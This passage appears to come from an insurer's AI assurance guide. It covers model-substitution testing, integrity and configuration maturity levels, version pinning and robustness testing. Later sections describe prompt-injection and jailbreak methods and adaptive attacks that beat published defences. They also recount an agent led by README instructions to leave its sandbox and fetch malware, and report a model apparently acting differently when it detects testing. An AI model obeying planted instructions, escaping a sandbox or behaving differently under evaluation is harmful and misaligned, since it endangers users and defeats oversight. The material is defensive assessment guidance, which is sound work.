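The document summariser's answers vary because language models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. A useful test has to compare many answers and allow for ordinary variation.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking whether an endpoint serves the expected model as a standard statistical problem. The researchers collected answers to the same prompts from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, and compared them position by position. If answers from the same source resemble each other much more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two models probably differ. The researchers set the threshold so that a faithful endpoint would fail 5% of the time.

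With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. When the whole model was replaced, the test caught every swap except some between closely related Llama models, where it caught about three in four.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, and 11 failed. Each test cost less than $1. If all 31 had been faithful, a 5% error rate would have produced only one or two failures. Compression, watermarks and incorrect settings can all change a model's answers, so a failure doesn't prove that a host was cheating. The results are too old to guide a choice of host today, but later researchers have built on the method.

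One weakness is that a dishonest host might recognise the test. Ten requests for the same odd passage look unusual, and the host could send them to the genuine model while giving other customers a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to look like normal traffic:

1. Send the endpoint 100 ordinary user prompts, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
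3. Score every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next words its words tend to be.
4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 trusted answers.
5. Check whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 should fall in each tenth. If they bunch together, the model is probably different. The test treats the models as different when the same model would produce a spread that uneven less than 5% of the time.

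The researchers simulated hosts that secretly used another version of the model to produce some share of the answers, from none to all. The table gives the detection rate averaged over that range, so a test no better than chance would score about 5%.

| Hidden change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 8 bits each | 5% for Gemma and Mistral, 13% for Llama |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 39% for Gemma, 59% for Mistral, 64% for Llama |
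| Hidden instructions that override the model's safety rules | 86% to 90% |

The test was good at finding hidden instructions but useless for detecting mild compression in two of the three models. Mild compression may change the answers too little to matter to the insurer, but passing the test doesn't prove that the host is running the exact weights it advertises.

False alarms also exceeded the 5% target. When the researchers ran the same model on a different graphics processor, their own test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials and the older test in 8% to 14%. In another case, the older test flagged a host every time because its answers lacked a leading space. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

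If the insurer runs a test every night, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year on a faithful endpoint. Acting only on two failures in a row would reduce that to about one, provided the failures are independent. They won't be if the cause is permanent, like the missing space. The insurer should therefore run the test many times on an endpoint it trusts, record how often it fails, and investigate when the rate rises.

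Both tests compare the endpoint with a trusted copy. Zhu's needs that copy on the tester's own machine, so it suits only open-weight models. For a closed model on a cloud platform, the insurer could use the maker's own API as the reference and send both services the same made-up medical reports. The staff assistant already calls its maker's API directly, so the insurer can compare its answers only with earlier ones, as part of drift monitoring.

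In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official APIs with "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to give access to well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

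These figures don't apply to large cloud platforms, because the researchers excluded documented channels such as Azure OpenAI. They don't extend the results even to the other 14 resellers they identified. They also treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and warn that an endpoint that passes today could change tomorrow. The insurer's main exposure is a developer who buys cheap access from a reseller. The insurer could avoid most of that risk by asking who runs the service and how requests reach the model's maker. Of the 17 resellers in the study, 15 were run by people who didn't clearly identify themselves.

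*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that software tests alone are "fundamentally unreliable". Tests of a model's text output need many queries and miss subtle model substitutions. Some APIs also reveal the probabilities behind each word, but these vary on real servers even when the model hasn't changed. The paper recommends trusted execution environments instead, which slowed the model only modestly in its experiments.

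The tests catch complete replacements and hidden instructions fairly well, so that verdict is too harsh for those cases, but it is right for mild compression. An assessor can accept a statistical test as a spot check on the provider's evidence, but not as a substitute for it.

### Where the ladders disagree

OWASP requires signatures and load-time checks from assurance level 1, but the SANS Institute questionnaire seems far more lenient. On its question about the AI supply chain, ad hoc manual checks score 2, an established process with documented vendor assessments scores 3, and automated model scanning during purchasing and deployment scores 4. Only a score of 5 requires "real-time integrity attestation".

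OWASP's levels apply to one system and the SANS stages to a whole programme, which explains part of the difference. But the SANS wording is also vague. Stage 5 is reasonable if "real-time integrity attestation" means hardware attestation, but much too late if it means checking a signature whenever a model loads, which takes about a minute with open-source tools.

The stage 4 wording could also mislead an assessor. A clean scan is useful, but it isn't evidence of integrity, because model scanners typically look for malicious code and a file without any can still be the wrong model.

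Automatic enforcement generally starts at level 4, but integrity verification needs some automation sooner because nobody can hash 140 GB of weights by hand. At level 3, the company's standard should require every self-hosted deployment to check signatures and hashes when it starts. Each team may set up its own check, so a careless team could still leave it out. At level 4, a shared platform should make the check impossible to skip. To test this, an assessor can try to load a copy of the weights with one byte changed, then intact files signed with an unknown key, both of which the platform should refuse.

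For hosted models, level 4 depends on evidence that the provider's software checks the files at every load. Level 5 requires an attestation that the deployer's own software can verify. If a provider doesn't offer this attestation, its customers can't go above level 4 for this practice, even if the provider completes security questionnaires.

The table below combines the OWASP, SANS and CoSAI documents with the general rule for levels. No standards body has published it. The levels are cumulative.

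| Level | Self-hosted | PaaS | API/SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | No integrity checks on models | No questions to the provider about integrity | No questions to the provider about integrity |
| 2, Repeatable | Staff compare the files of known models with the maker's hashes after download. **Evidence:** dated results in a register | Staff ask which model the provider runs and how it checks the files. **Evidence:** dated replies | Staff record the model, the seller and the route to the model's maker, and ask how the provider checks the files. **Evidence:** inventory entries and dated replies |
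| 3, Defined | A standard requires approved sources, safe file formats, signed manifests, and checks at deployment and load. **Evidence:** the standard, signed manifests, and load logs from every deployment | A standard requires current provider evidence for the exact service, and a substitution test where a reference model exists. **Evidence:** audit reports or signed statements, and test results | A standard requires current provider evidence, a documented route to the maker, and a log of any model identifier returned. **Evidence:** provider documents and sample logs |
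| 4, Capable | A shared platform refuses altered or unapproved models, and staff measure its coverage. **Evidence:** refusal logs, coverage figures, and a failed attempt to load an altered file | The provider's software checks files at every load, and the deployer runs scheduled substitution tests with known error rates. **Evidence:** the provider's check records, test history and false alarm rate | The provider's software checks files at every load, and the deployer's software blocks unapproved services and flags unexpected identifiers. **Evidence:** the provider's check records, and logs of blocks and alerts |
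| 5, Efficient | Checks run continuously, with hardware attestation for high-risk models, and staff revise them after failures and new attacks. **Evidence:** attestation records and dated changes to the checks | The deployer's software verifies a hardware attestation before it sends data. **Evidence:** attestation logs, including refused connections | As for PaaS, where the provider offers attestation; otherwise the level stays at 4. **Evidence:** attestation logs, including refused connections |

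## Secure configuration at each level

The insurer needs a configuration baseline, which is a list of approved settings for the claims model and the software that serves it. Without one, a server could load the correct model but let anyone on the internet use it. Each entry should have an exact value, an owner and a way to check it. For example, an entry should read "accept connections only from the claims gateway, on port 443" rather than "restrict network access", which is too vague to check.

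NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* follows this pattern for models on protected hardware. It lists the permitted traffic in each direction, forbids remote logins and administrator shells, and names the team responsible for each group of settings. It also includes tests that ought to fail, such as starting a modified software image. If the image starts, the rule against it is not being enforced.

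### Twelve settings to check

The table shows who controls each setting. "Shared" means that the deployer can change part of it and the provider controls the rest.

| Setting | What can go wrong | Self-hosted | PaaS | API/SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Strangers can reach the endpoint | Deployer | Deployer, if the platform offers private networking | Provider |
| Authentication | Anyone who reaches the endpoint can use it | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer manages its keys and accounts |
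| Storage of keys | One stolen key opens several systems | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Outbound access | An intruder or a tricked model sends data out | Deployer | Shared | Deployer chooses which tools and connectors to switch on |
| Patching | Attackers use a known flaw in the serving software | Deployer | Provider | Provider |
| Code execution at load | A model package runs an attacker's commands | Deployer | Provider, unless the deployer uploads a model | Provider |
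| Generation limits | Answers are cut short, erratic or expensive | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer with an API, usually the vendor with SaaS |
| Usage limits | One user or thief takes all the capacity | Deployer | Shared | Shared |
| Guardrails | A filter is off, too weak or easy to bypass | Deployer | Shared | Shared |
| Data retention | Somebody steals old prompts and answers | Deployer | Shared | Provider, within the options it offers |
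| Fallback routing | An unapproved model answers | Deployer | Shared | Mostly the provider |
| Model version | The model changes without approval | Deployer | Deployer chooses from the provider's list | Deployer with an API, usually the vendor with SaaS |

*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an unsigned blog post, guesses that teams using models through APIs control perhaps 10% of what OWASP's verification standard covers. For configuration, that figure is too low for developers, who have some control over most items in the table. It may be about right for a company that buys software with a built-in model.

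Chapter 4 of OWASP's standard, on infrastructure, configuration and deployment, covers roughly the first half of the table. OWASP's *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), an inventory of controls from a working draft, lists the chapter's main measures. These include blocking all network traffic except approved connections, separating test systems from live ones, and keeping keys out of code and software images. The draft puts usage limits in chapter 2, rollback in chapter 3 and limits on output in chapter 7. An assessor who tests only chapter 4 would miss most of the settings that affect a model's answers.

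### Endpoints open to the internet

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers* reports that security researchers at SentinelLABS, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the servers were in China.

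The total includes many servers that were online only briefly. About 36% appeared in the scan exactly once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The roughly 23,000 persistent servers are a better measure of the lasting problem. Over 48% of all servers advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model trigger functions in other software. Tool calling makes an open endpoint more dangerous, but the scan did not record which tools, if any, were connected.

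*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated in May 2026 that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed. The number may have grown, but a running total from one scan isn't directly comparable with another company's estimate. Neither figure gives the share of deployers who make this mistake, because nobody knows how many Ollama servers are properly hidden.

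Many of the exposed machines were on home and telecom networks. For a company, a more likely problem is a test server that an engineer opened to the internet for an afternoon and forgot. It won't be in the inventory, so the company has to scan its own internet addresses from outside to find it. The baseline should also require a login even on endpoints that only internal systems can reach, so that one wrong network setting doesn't let strangers in.

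RAND recommends giving each application its own key with the fewest permissions it needs. The insurer could then cancel the summariser's key without interrupting the staff assistant. RAND also recommends limiting how many requests each user or system can make. Without such limits, a spammer can use an exposed server to generate phishing emails continuously at the owner's expense.

### Flaws in serving software

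The flaw that prompted Cyera's estimate, nicknamed Bleeding Llama, let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory with three requests and no login. That memory could contain API keys, the model's standing instructions and other users' conversations. The flaw had a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 of vLLM, another widely used server, also had a serious flaw, which put exposed endpoints at risk if they accepted input other than text.

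Ollama's developers released the fix on 25 February 2026, 69 days before Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. Teams that installed routine updates every month were protected before the disclosure, but those that waited for critical warnings stayed vulnerable until then and had to patch when attackers could also read about the flaw. The baseline therefore needs a deadline for routine updates and a much shorter one for critical flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate allows 48 hours for the most critical flaws, which is a reasonable upper limit for the shorter deadline.

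A minimum safe version is a better baseline entry than "automatic updates: on", because an assessor can check each server against it. Automatic updaters may also be insecure themselves. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's because it had unpatched flaws that could let an attacker run code.

Serving software can also run code that comes with a model. Besides banning pickle files, the insurer should turn off any loading option that runs code from a model's repository. If a model needs that code, the insurer can run the model in a sandbox without network access, a measure OWASP lists for untrusted models. Any malicious code in the package would then be unable to send out stolen data.

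### Outbound connections

The claims model needs access to the claims database and the logging system, but not to the web. Many servers can still connect to any address because that makes software easier to install.

In March 2026, the security company PromptArmor found a way to exploit this in an AI agent from Snowflake, a data platform. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security*, instructions hidden in a software project's README file could make the agent download malware, which could then use stored login tokens to steal data and delete tables. The agent normally ran commands in a sandbox, but it could set a flag to run them outside. Snowflake fixed the flaw. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the download, provided the agent couldn't change the firewall's rules.

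Open outbound access is also dangerous in security tests. Suppose the insurer tells an AI agent to break into a copy of its claims system, and tells it that everything it can reach is part of a simulation. If the test network is connected to the internet, the agent could attack a real company's server while following its instructions.

The insurer would be wrong to rely on a written instruction where it needs a network rule. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside address from the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

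On a cloud platform, the deployer can restrict outbound traffic only if the provider offers a setting for it. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry has a setting that limits outbound connections to approved domains. Trend Micro's *Unrestricted Outbound Network Access* explains that an auditor can check this setting from the command line but not in the web portal, so a portal screenshot can't be used as evidence of it. For Google's Vertex AI, Trend Micro's *Use VPC Service Controls for Vertex AI* recommends a network perimeter that allows only trusted parties to reach the data.

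### Settings that affect the answers

Limiting the length of answers saves money but can cut off information. Suppose the insurer caps summaries at 300 tokens (short pieces of text) and the summary of a long medical report needs 450. The summariser will stop two-thirds of the way through, perhaps just before it mentions an old injury. The baseline should set the cap and require the application to flag every summary that reaches it. The baseline should also keep randomness low for the claims model, so that the same claim is less likely to get different recommendations.

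Besides requiring guardrails to be on, the baseline should specify each filter's threshold and what happens if the filter doesn't respond. If the application sends the request to the model anyway, an attacker may be able to bypass the filter just by overloading it. OWASP's standard requires screening for malicious instructions, but *The First Real Standard for AI Security* criticizes it for setting no detection rate or acceptable number of false alarms. The insurer therefore has to choose its own thresholds, using the results of robustness testing.

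Each company that stores the data needs its own retention setting. For the summariser, those companies could include the insurer, the cloud company and possibly the model's maker. Deployers easily overlook their own logs. To investigate a bad summary, the insurer needs a log of the time, the user, the model identifier and which medical report the model read, but not another full copy of the report.

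Fallback models need the same approval and settings as the main model. For the summariser, the safest fallback may be an error message, because the adjuster can still read the original report. A customer service tool that must stay online needs an approved second model, which the insurer should test before the first one fails.

### Version pinning

Model makers often offer a model under two kinds of name. A dated version, such as the made-up "summary-2026-03-15", always refers to the same release. An alias, such as "summary-latest", refers to whichever release the maker currently recommends. If the insurer's application uses the alias, its model can change overnight without the insurer doing anything.

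FINOS's *Model Version Pinning* requires every call to a model from a live application to specify an explicit version. An assessor can test this by searching the code and the gateway's logs for aliases. Unpinned versions are also a problem in server software, and OWASP lists using software images tagged "latest" in live systems as a common mistake.

A pin is strongest for a self-hosted model, because the insurer can fix the exact files by their hashes. For a hosted model, a pin fixes only the version the provider names. The provider may still change its filters or servers, so the insurer needs drift monitoring to catch unannounced changes.

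Pinning also has drawbacks, mainly because providers eventually retire old versions. An application pinned to a retired version may stop working, or the provider may redirect it to a newer one. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* advises financial firms to get contractual commitments such as advance notice of retirement, detailed release notes and a reasonable period for migration. It also recommends asking for a way to test new versions before moving to them.

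The retirement notice has to be longer than the deployer's approval process. If the insurer needs 45 days to test and approve a new summariser but gets 30 days' notice, it will have 15 days with either no summariser or an unapproved one. A small customer may not be able to negotiate longer notice, but it can start testing each new version when it is released, so that an approved replacement is ready before the maker announces the old version's retirement date.

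A pinned model can also miss a security improvement. If researchers publish a trick that makes the old version ignore its instructions, and the maker fixes it only in the new one, the insurer's pinned model remains vulnerable. Every pin should have a review date, and a serious new attack should trigger an earlier review. In the meantime, the insurer could add a filter or restrict what the model may do.

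This trade-off applies much less to serving software. Fixing Bleeding Llama required updating Ollama but not changing the model. The baseline should list the model and server versions separately, so that a rule against changing the model doesn't delay a server patch. A short retest after each patch is still sensible, because a new server version can slightly change the model's answers.

When the insurer upgrades, FINOS recommends checking performance, bias, security and connections to other systems before a gradual release. The insurer might send 5% of reports to the new summariser for a week, compare the results and then move the rest. It also needs a tested way to return to the old version. With a hosted model, it can do so only while the provider still serves that version, so it shouldn't wait until the last week before the old version is retired to switch.

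Some services offer no pin at all, especially software with a built-in model. The assessor shouldn't mark pinning "not applicable", since the model can still change. The insurer has a few options:

- reach the same model through an API or cloud platform that does offer dated versions
- ask the vendor for notice of changes, and run a fixed set of tests on a schedule
- limit the service to work where a sudden change would do little harm, such as drafting letters that an employee reads before sending.

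If the organization keeps a service that doesn't let it pin the model version, a named person should accept the risk in writing, with an expiry date. For a model that recommended which claims to pay, the lack of version pinning would be a good reason to choose another product.

### Why a pass rate isn't enough

A company with a higher overall score can have the more urgent problem. Suppose a larger company checks all 12 settings on each of its 40 endpoints and passes 456 of the 480 checks, so its dashboard shows 95%. Two of its 24 failures are missing passwords on endpoints that are open to the internet. Another company passes only 432 of 480 checks, or 90%, but its 48 failures are all minor, such as logs kept a week too long.

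Weighting the checks doesn't necessarily help. If the password check counts ten times as much as each of the others, the first company scores 798 out of 840, which is still exactly 95%. The company loses more points for the two failures, but it also earns more for the 38 endpoints with passwords.

At level 4, a company should count its open critical deviations separately. A critical deviation is one that could by itself let an outsider use the model, run code on the server or read sensitive data. Examples include a public endpoint with no password and model-serving software with a known critical flaw that attackers can reach. For high-risk systems, the company could also count an unapproved fallback model as critical.

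The company should also measure how long each critical deviation lasts, starting from when the setting went wrong. If it checks its endpoints every 90 days, a mistake made at a random time will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. If the company then fixes the mistake in four hours, a dashboard that counts from discovery will show a four-hour deviation, even though the endpoint was misconfigured for about six weeks. If the logs don't show when the mistake happened, the company can count from the last check that the endpoint passed.

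"Two open critical deviations, the older one for 19 days" is more useful to a board than "95% compliant". The percentage can still show whether routine maintenance is improving if it appears beside the number of endpoints the company has checked. That number is needed because a forgotten test server isn't among the 480 checks and so can't lower the score.

Level 4 also requires software to prevent many of these deviations. On Azure, for example, an administrator can set a policy that blocks the deployment of any model outside an approved list. An assessor can test the policy by trying to deploy one approved model and one unapproved model. If a critical deviation gets past such controls, the company can still be at level 4, provided it finds and fixes the problem within the deadline it set for itself.

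The requirements below combine the OWASP, FINOS, RAND and Cloud Security Alliance documents with the general rule for levels, and are not a published standard. Each level includes the requirements of all lower levels.

| Level | Self-hosted | PaaS | API/SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | No approved settings for models or their servers | No approved settings for AI services | No approved settings for AI services |
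| 2, Repeatable | Staff check exposure, logins, outbound access and software versions on known servers by hand. **Evidence:** dated checklists and results of outside scans | Staff check access, network settings, retention and model versions for known services by hand. **Evidence:** dated configuration exports | Staff record the model version or alias, retention period, active features and key holders for known services. **Evidence:** dated inventory entries and screenshots |
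| 3, Defined | A written baseline covers all 12 settings on every server, with deadlines for patches and expiry dates for exceptions. **Evidence:** the baseline, exports from every server, and the exception list | A written baseline covers every setting the platform offers and requires dated versions and approved fallbacks. The provider shows that it patches its servers. **Evidence:** the baseline, exports, version logs and a relevant audit report | A written baseline covers every service and requires dated versions where the provider offers them. A named person approves any service without one. **Evidence:** the baseline, settings records, sample calls and signed exceptions |
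| 4, Capable | Software blocks critical deviations at deployment and checks live servers every day. Staff track open critical deviations and time to repair. **Evidence:** block logs, start and repair times, and a failed attempt to deploy an endpoint without a login | Cloud policies refuse unapproved models and network settings. Staff track open critical deviations and time to repair. **Evidence:** policy exports, start and repair times, and a refused test deployment | A gateway blocks aliases and unapproved services, and software checks vendor settings where the vendor allows it. Staff track open critical deviations and time to repair. **Evidence:** gateway logs, start and repair times, and a refused test call |
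| 5, Efficient | Software checks settings continuously and repairs critical deviations or shuts down the endpoint. Staff revise the baseline after incidents and new flaws. **Evidence:** repair logs and dated changes to the baseline | As for self-hosted, for the settings the deployer controls. Staff also keep a tested replacement ready for each pinned model. **Evidence:** repair logs, baseline changes and replacement test results | As for PaaS, where the provider lets software read and change the settings; otherwise the level stays at 4. **Evidence:** repair logs, baseline changes and replacement test results |

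## Robustness testing at each level

The insurer's claims model can have the right files and settings and still recommend paying a fraudulent claim because of a sentence hidden in an invoice. Robustness testing measures how often this happens, mainly through the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve a harmful result. That rate depends on what counts as an attempt, who judges success and how hard the testers try, so a company can lower it without making the system safer.

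### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial inputs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes the two best-known attacks on language models by who carries them out. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its designer prohibited, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a fraudulent invoice, so that the system acts against its user.

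"Adversarial input" is an older and broader term for an input, including an image, that someone has altered to make a model give the wrong answer. For example, a fraudster might change a photo of a dented car in ways no adjuster would notice, so that a model doubles its estimate of the repair cost.

Prompt injection is the insurer's main worry for the claims model and the document summariser, because both read documents from outsiders. The staff assistant is more exposed to jailbreaks. The worst jailbreak for the insurer would probably be an employee getting the assistant to reveal a colleague's medical claim, rather than anything involving weapons.

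### Running a test

OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing* puts several steps before the first attack: defining objectives and scope, understanding the system, identifying threats and developing attack scenarios. For the claims model, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Define the harmful results. "The model recommends quick payment for a claim that should go to an adjuster" is something a tester can check. "The model behaves unsafely" isn't.
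2. Describe the attacker, such as a policyholder with several days, $1,000 and no inside help.
3. Choose the attacks, including some that testers design for this application.
4. Set the number of attempts and the pass threshold.
5. Attack the whole application, then the model by itself.
6. Record every attempt, with the versions of the model, settings, attacks and scoring method.
7. Fix the weaknesses and test again.

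A deployer has to set the pass threshold before it sees the results. Suppose the insurer plans to launch on Monday and learns on Friday that four of 300 attacks worked. Without a threshold, somebody will argue that four is low enough to launch. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires safety tests with defined pass and fail thresholds even at assurance level 1, but leaves the numbers to the deployer.

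Testers should attack the whole application because parts other than the model can change the result. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in its claude.ai app made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no standing instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a test result for one wouldn't hold for the other.

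At assurance level 2, OWASP's chapter 3 extends security testing to connected tools, retrieved documents, memory and guardrails. Testing the model alone is still useful because it shows the insurer how much protection would remain if a filter failed.

The testers also need to run ordinary claims through the system and count how many it wrongly blocks, because a filter that rejected every invoice would have an attack success rate of zero. The pass threshold should cover both numbers.

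Judging whether an attack succeeded is easy for the claims model. The tester submits the same made-up claim with and without the attack, and software compares the two recommendations. Judging success is much harder for the staff assistant, because somebody has to decide whether a paragraph of text is harmful. Companies often use another AI model to decide, but Nasr and colleagues warn that such models can be unreliable, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

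Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe research on jailbreaks as fragmented, with no common definitions or evaluation criteria. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench*, a page of released test results, treats different judges' decisions as separate grading protocols. The insurer should do the same, because if it replaces the judge between March and June, it can't tell whether a lower rate in June means a safer assistant or a more lenient judge.

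Teams should retest after any change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its tools. This includes compressing the weights, which OWASP covers in requirement C3.2.7.

The insurer can find test designs in OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*. It includes tests for whether an attacker can tell that a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct that data from the model's answers. The insurer would need both kinds of test if it fine-tuned the summariser on old medical reports. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, which may change, so test records should name the version.

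### Testing on a provider's service

The insurer needs the provider's permission to attack a model on the provider's service. A provider's terms may prohibit very large numbers of automated requests or attempts to bypass its safeguards, even by a well-intentioned customer. Terms differ and change, so the insurer should keep a dated copy and get written permission for anything the terms leave unclear.

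A sensible request would cover the insurer's own application, in its own account, with made-up data. To test the document summariser, the insurer can check whether text planted in a fake medical report makes the summary leave out an old injury. This doesn't involve asking for dangerous content, attacking the provider's servers or accessing another customer's data. The insurer should also use a separate test account, because the provider might suspend an account that sends hundreds of attacks, and the adjusters need the summariser to keep working.

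Customers have fewer parts to test in software they buy, but Bozdemir still recommends in *The AI Security Playbook* that they routinely check it for data leaks and unsafe answers by using it as a real user would.

For everything else, the insurer needs the provider's own results. In the SANS Institute questionnaire, a company reaches stage 3 on vendor validation only if it requires adversarial test results during procurement. The insurer should ask which version the provider tested, how many attempts it made and whether safeguards were on. If the terms forbid testing and the provider shares no results, the insurer has not met the robustness testing requirement for that service.

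### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose the insurer's testers make 300 varied attempts on the claims model and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be even smaller. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%.

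If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The highest plausible success rate *p* after *n* failed attempts satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and 3/*n* approximates *p* well for all but small tests.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance within 100 attempts at that rate |
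|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A team that tries 30 attacks by hand and reports "no vulnerabilities found" has shown very little. Reports of attack success rates should always include the number of attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Sending the same attack 300 times with small changes in wording is closer to one attempt than to 300. Targets also differ in difficulty. Suppose the claims model reads ten types of document, and testers succeed half the time with one type and never with the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives an attacker a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The actual chance is nearly 100% with the weak type and zero with the others.

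Published figures show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the 4.7% rate would have risen to 38% within ten and over 99% within 100. The formula therefore poorly predicts the result of a long attack from a single-attempt rate, so it is better to run long attacks and measure how often they succeed.

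An average can also hide a weak spot. If 30 of the insurer's 300 test claims had handwritten invoices, and all three successes were among them, the overall rate would be 1% but the rate for handwritten invoices would be 10%. At assurance level 2, OWASP's *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a March 2026 draft chapter, calls for separate results for each meaningful subgroup when testing security-relevant classifiers such as those used for fraud scoring.

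Small tests are just as unreliable for comparing versions. Suppose one attack in 300 worked on the old claims model and four in 300 worked on the new one. If the two versions were equally robust, five successes would split at least that badly against the new one about 19% of the time. The insurer should run more attempts before concluding that the upgrade made the model less robust. It should study the four successes anyway, since each is a real weakness.

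### Attackers who adapt

Many companies run the same set of attacks on every release. This is inexpensive and makes releases easy to compare, but the results become less informative with use. Engineers block the attacks that worked and run the set again, and the attack success rate falls to zero, though they may have blocked only those attacks. A real attacker studies the defence and adjusts each attempt based on the response to the last one.

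Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers attacked each one with methods that repeatedly generated attempts, scored them and improved on the best. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

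The defences were of four kinds, and none held:

- Two that rely on carefully written instructions had success rates as low as 1% against a fixed set of attacks, and above 95% against adaptive ones.
- One that trains the model on earlier attacks went from 2% to 96%.
- Of four filters that try to detect attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.
- One that relies on a hidden check failed 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check, and 95% when the attacker did.

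The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates don't predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. The researchers used a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the rates don't rank them. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But the study does undermine claims of robustness that rest on a fixed set of attacks, since the same defence can have a 1% attack success rate on a fixed set and a 95% rate against the researchers' attacks.

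Newer models have improved most against fixed attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that it was. The models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises of a harmful request almost never worked any more, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. A company that tested one of these models only with disguised requests would have found almost no failures.

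Fixed test sets also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS Lab marks JailbreakBench as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, makes better use of public attacks by measuring a "resilience gap". It scores a model on ordinary test questions, then again under well-known jailbreaks with the same judges, and reports the difference. If 98% of the answers were safe before the attack and 80% under it, the gap would be 18 percentage points. This is a reasonable way to compare products, but attackers can also use jailbreaks that the test doesn't cover.

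The insurer should keep its fixed set to catch old weaknesses that return, but base its attack success rate on adaptive attacks. Its own engineers can run some of these by spending a few days trying to break each defence they build. Outside testers are more likely to find what the engineers missed, and they should get full details of the defences because a determined attacker may work them out.

An open-weight model makes adaptation easier. A fraudster who learns which model the insurer uses can download it and practise thousands of times offline, where the insurer's usage limits don't apply. The fraudster may then need to submit only one claim to succeed, so testers should also practise offline before they start counting their attempts on the live application.

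A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Those audits examined the model's general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the results. At assurance level 3, OWASP's draft chapter requires checking for this difference in behaviour. A simple precaution at any level is to use realistic claims, with plausible names and amounts, so that a test file looks like any other.

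### A large competition and the 2026 system cards

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute to run a competition that was then the largest public test of AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs for a share of $171,800. They tried to make the agents leak private information, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt a harmful goal. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

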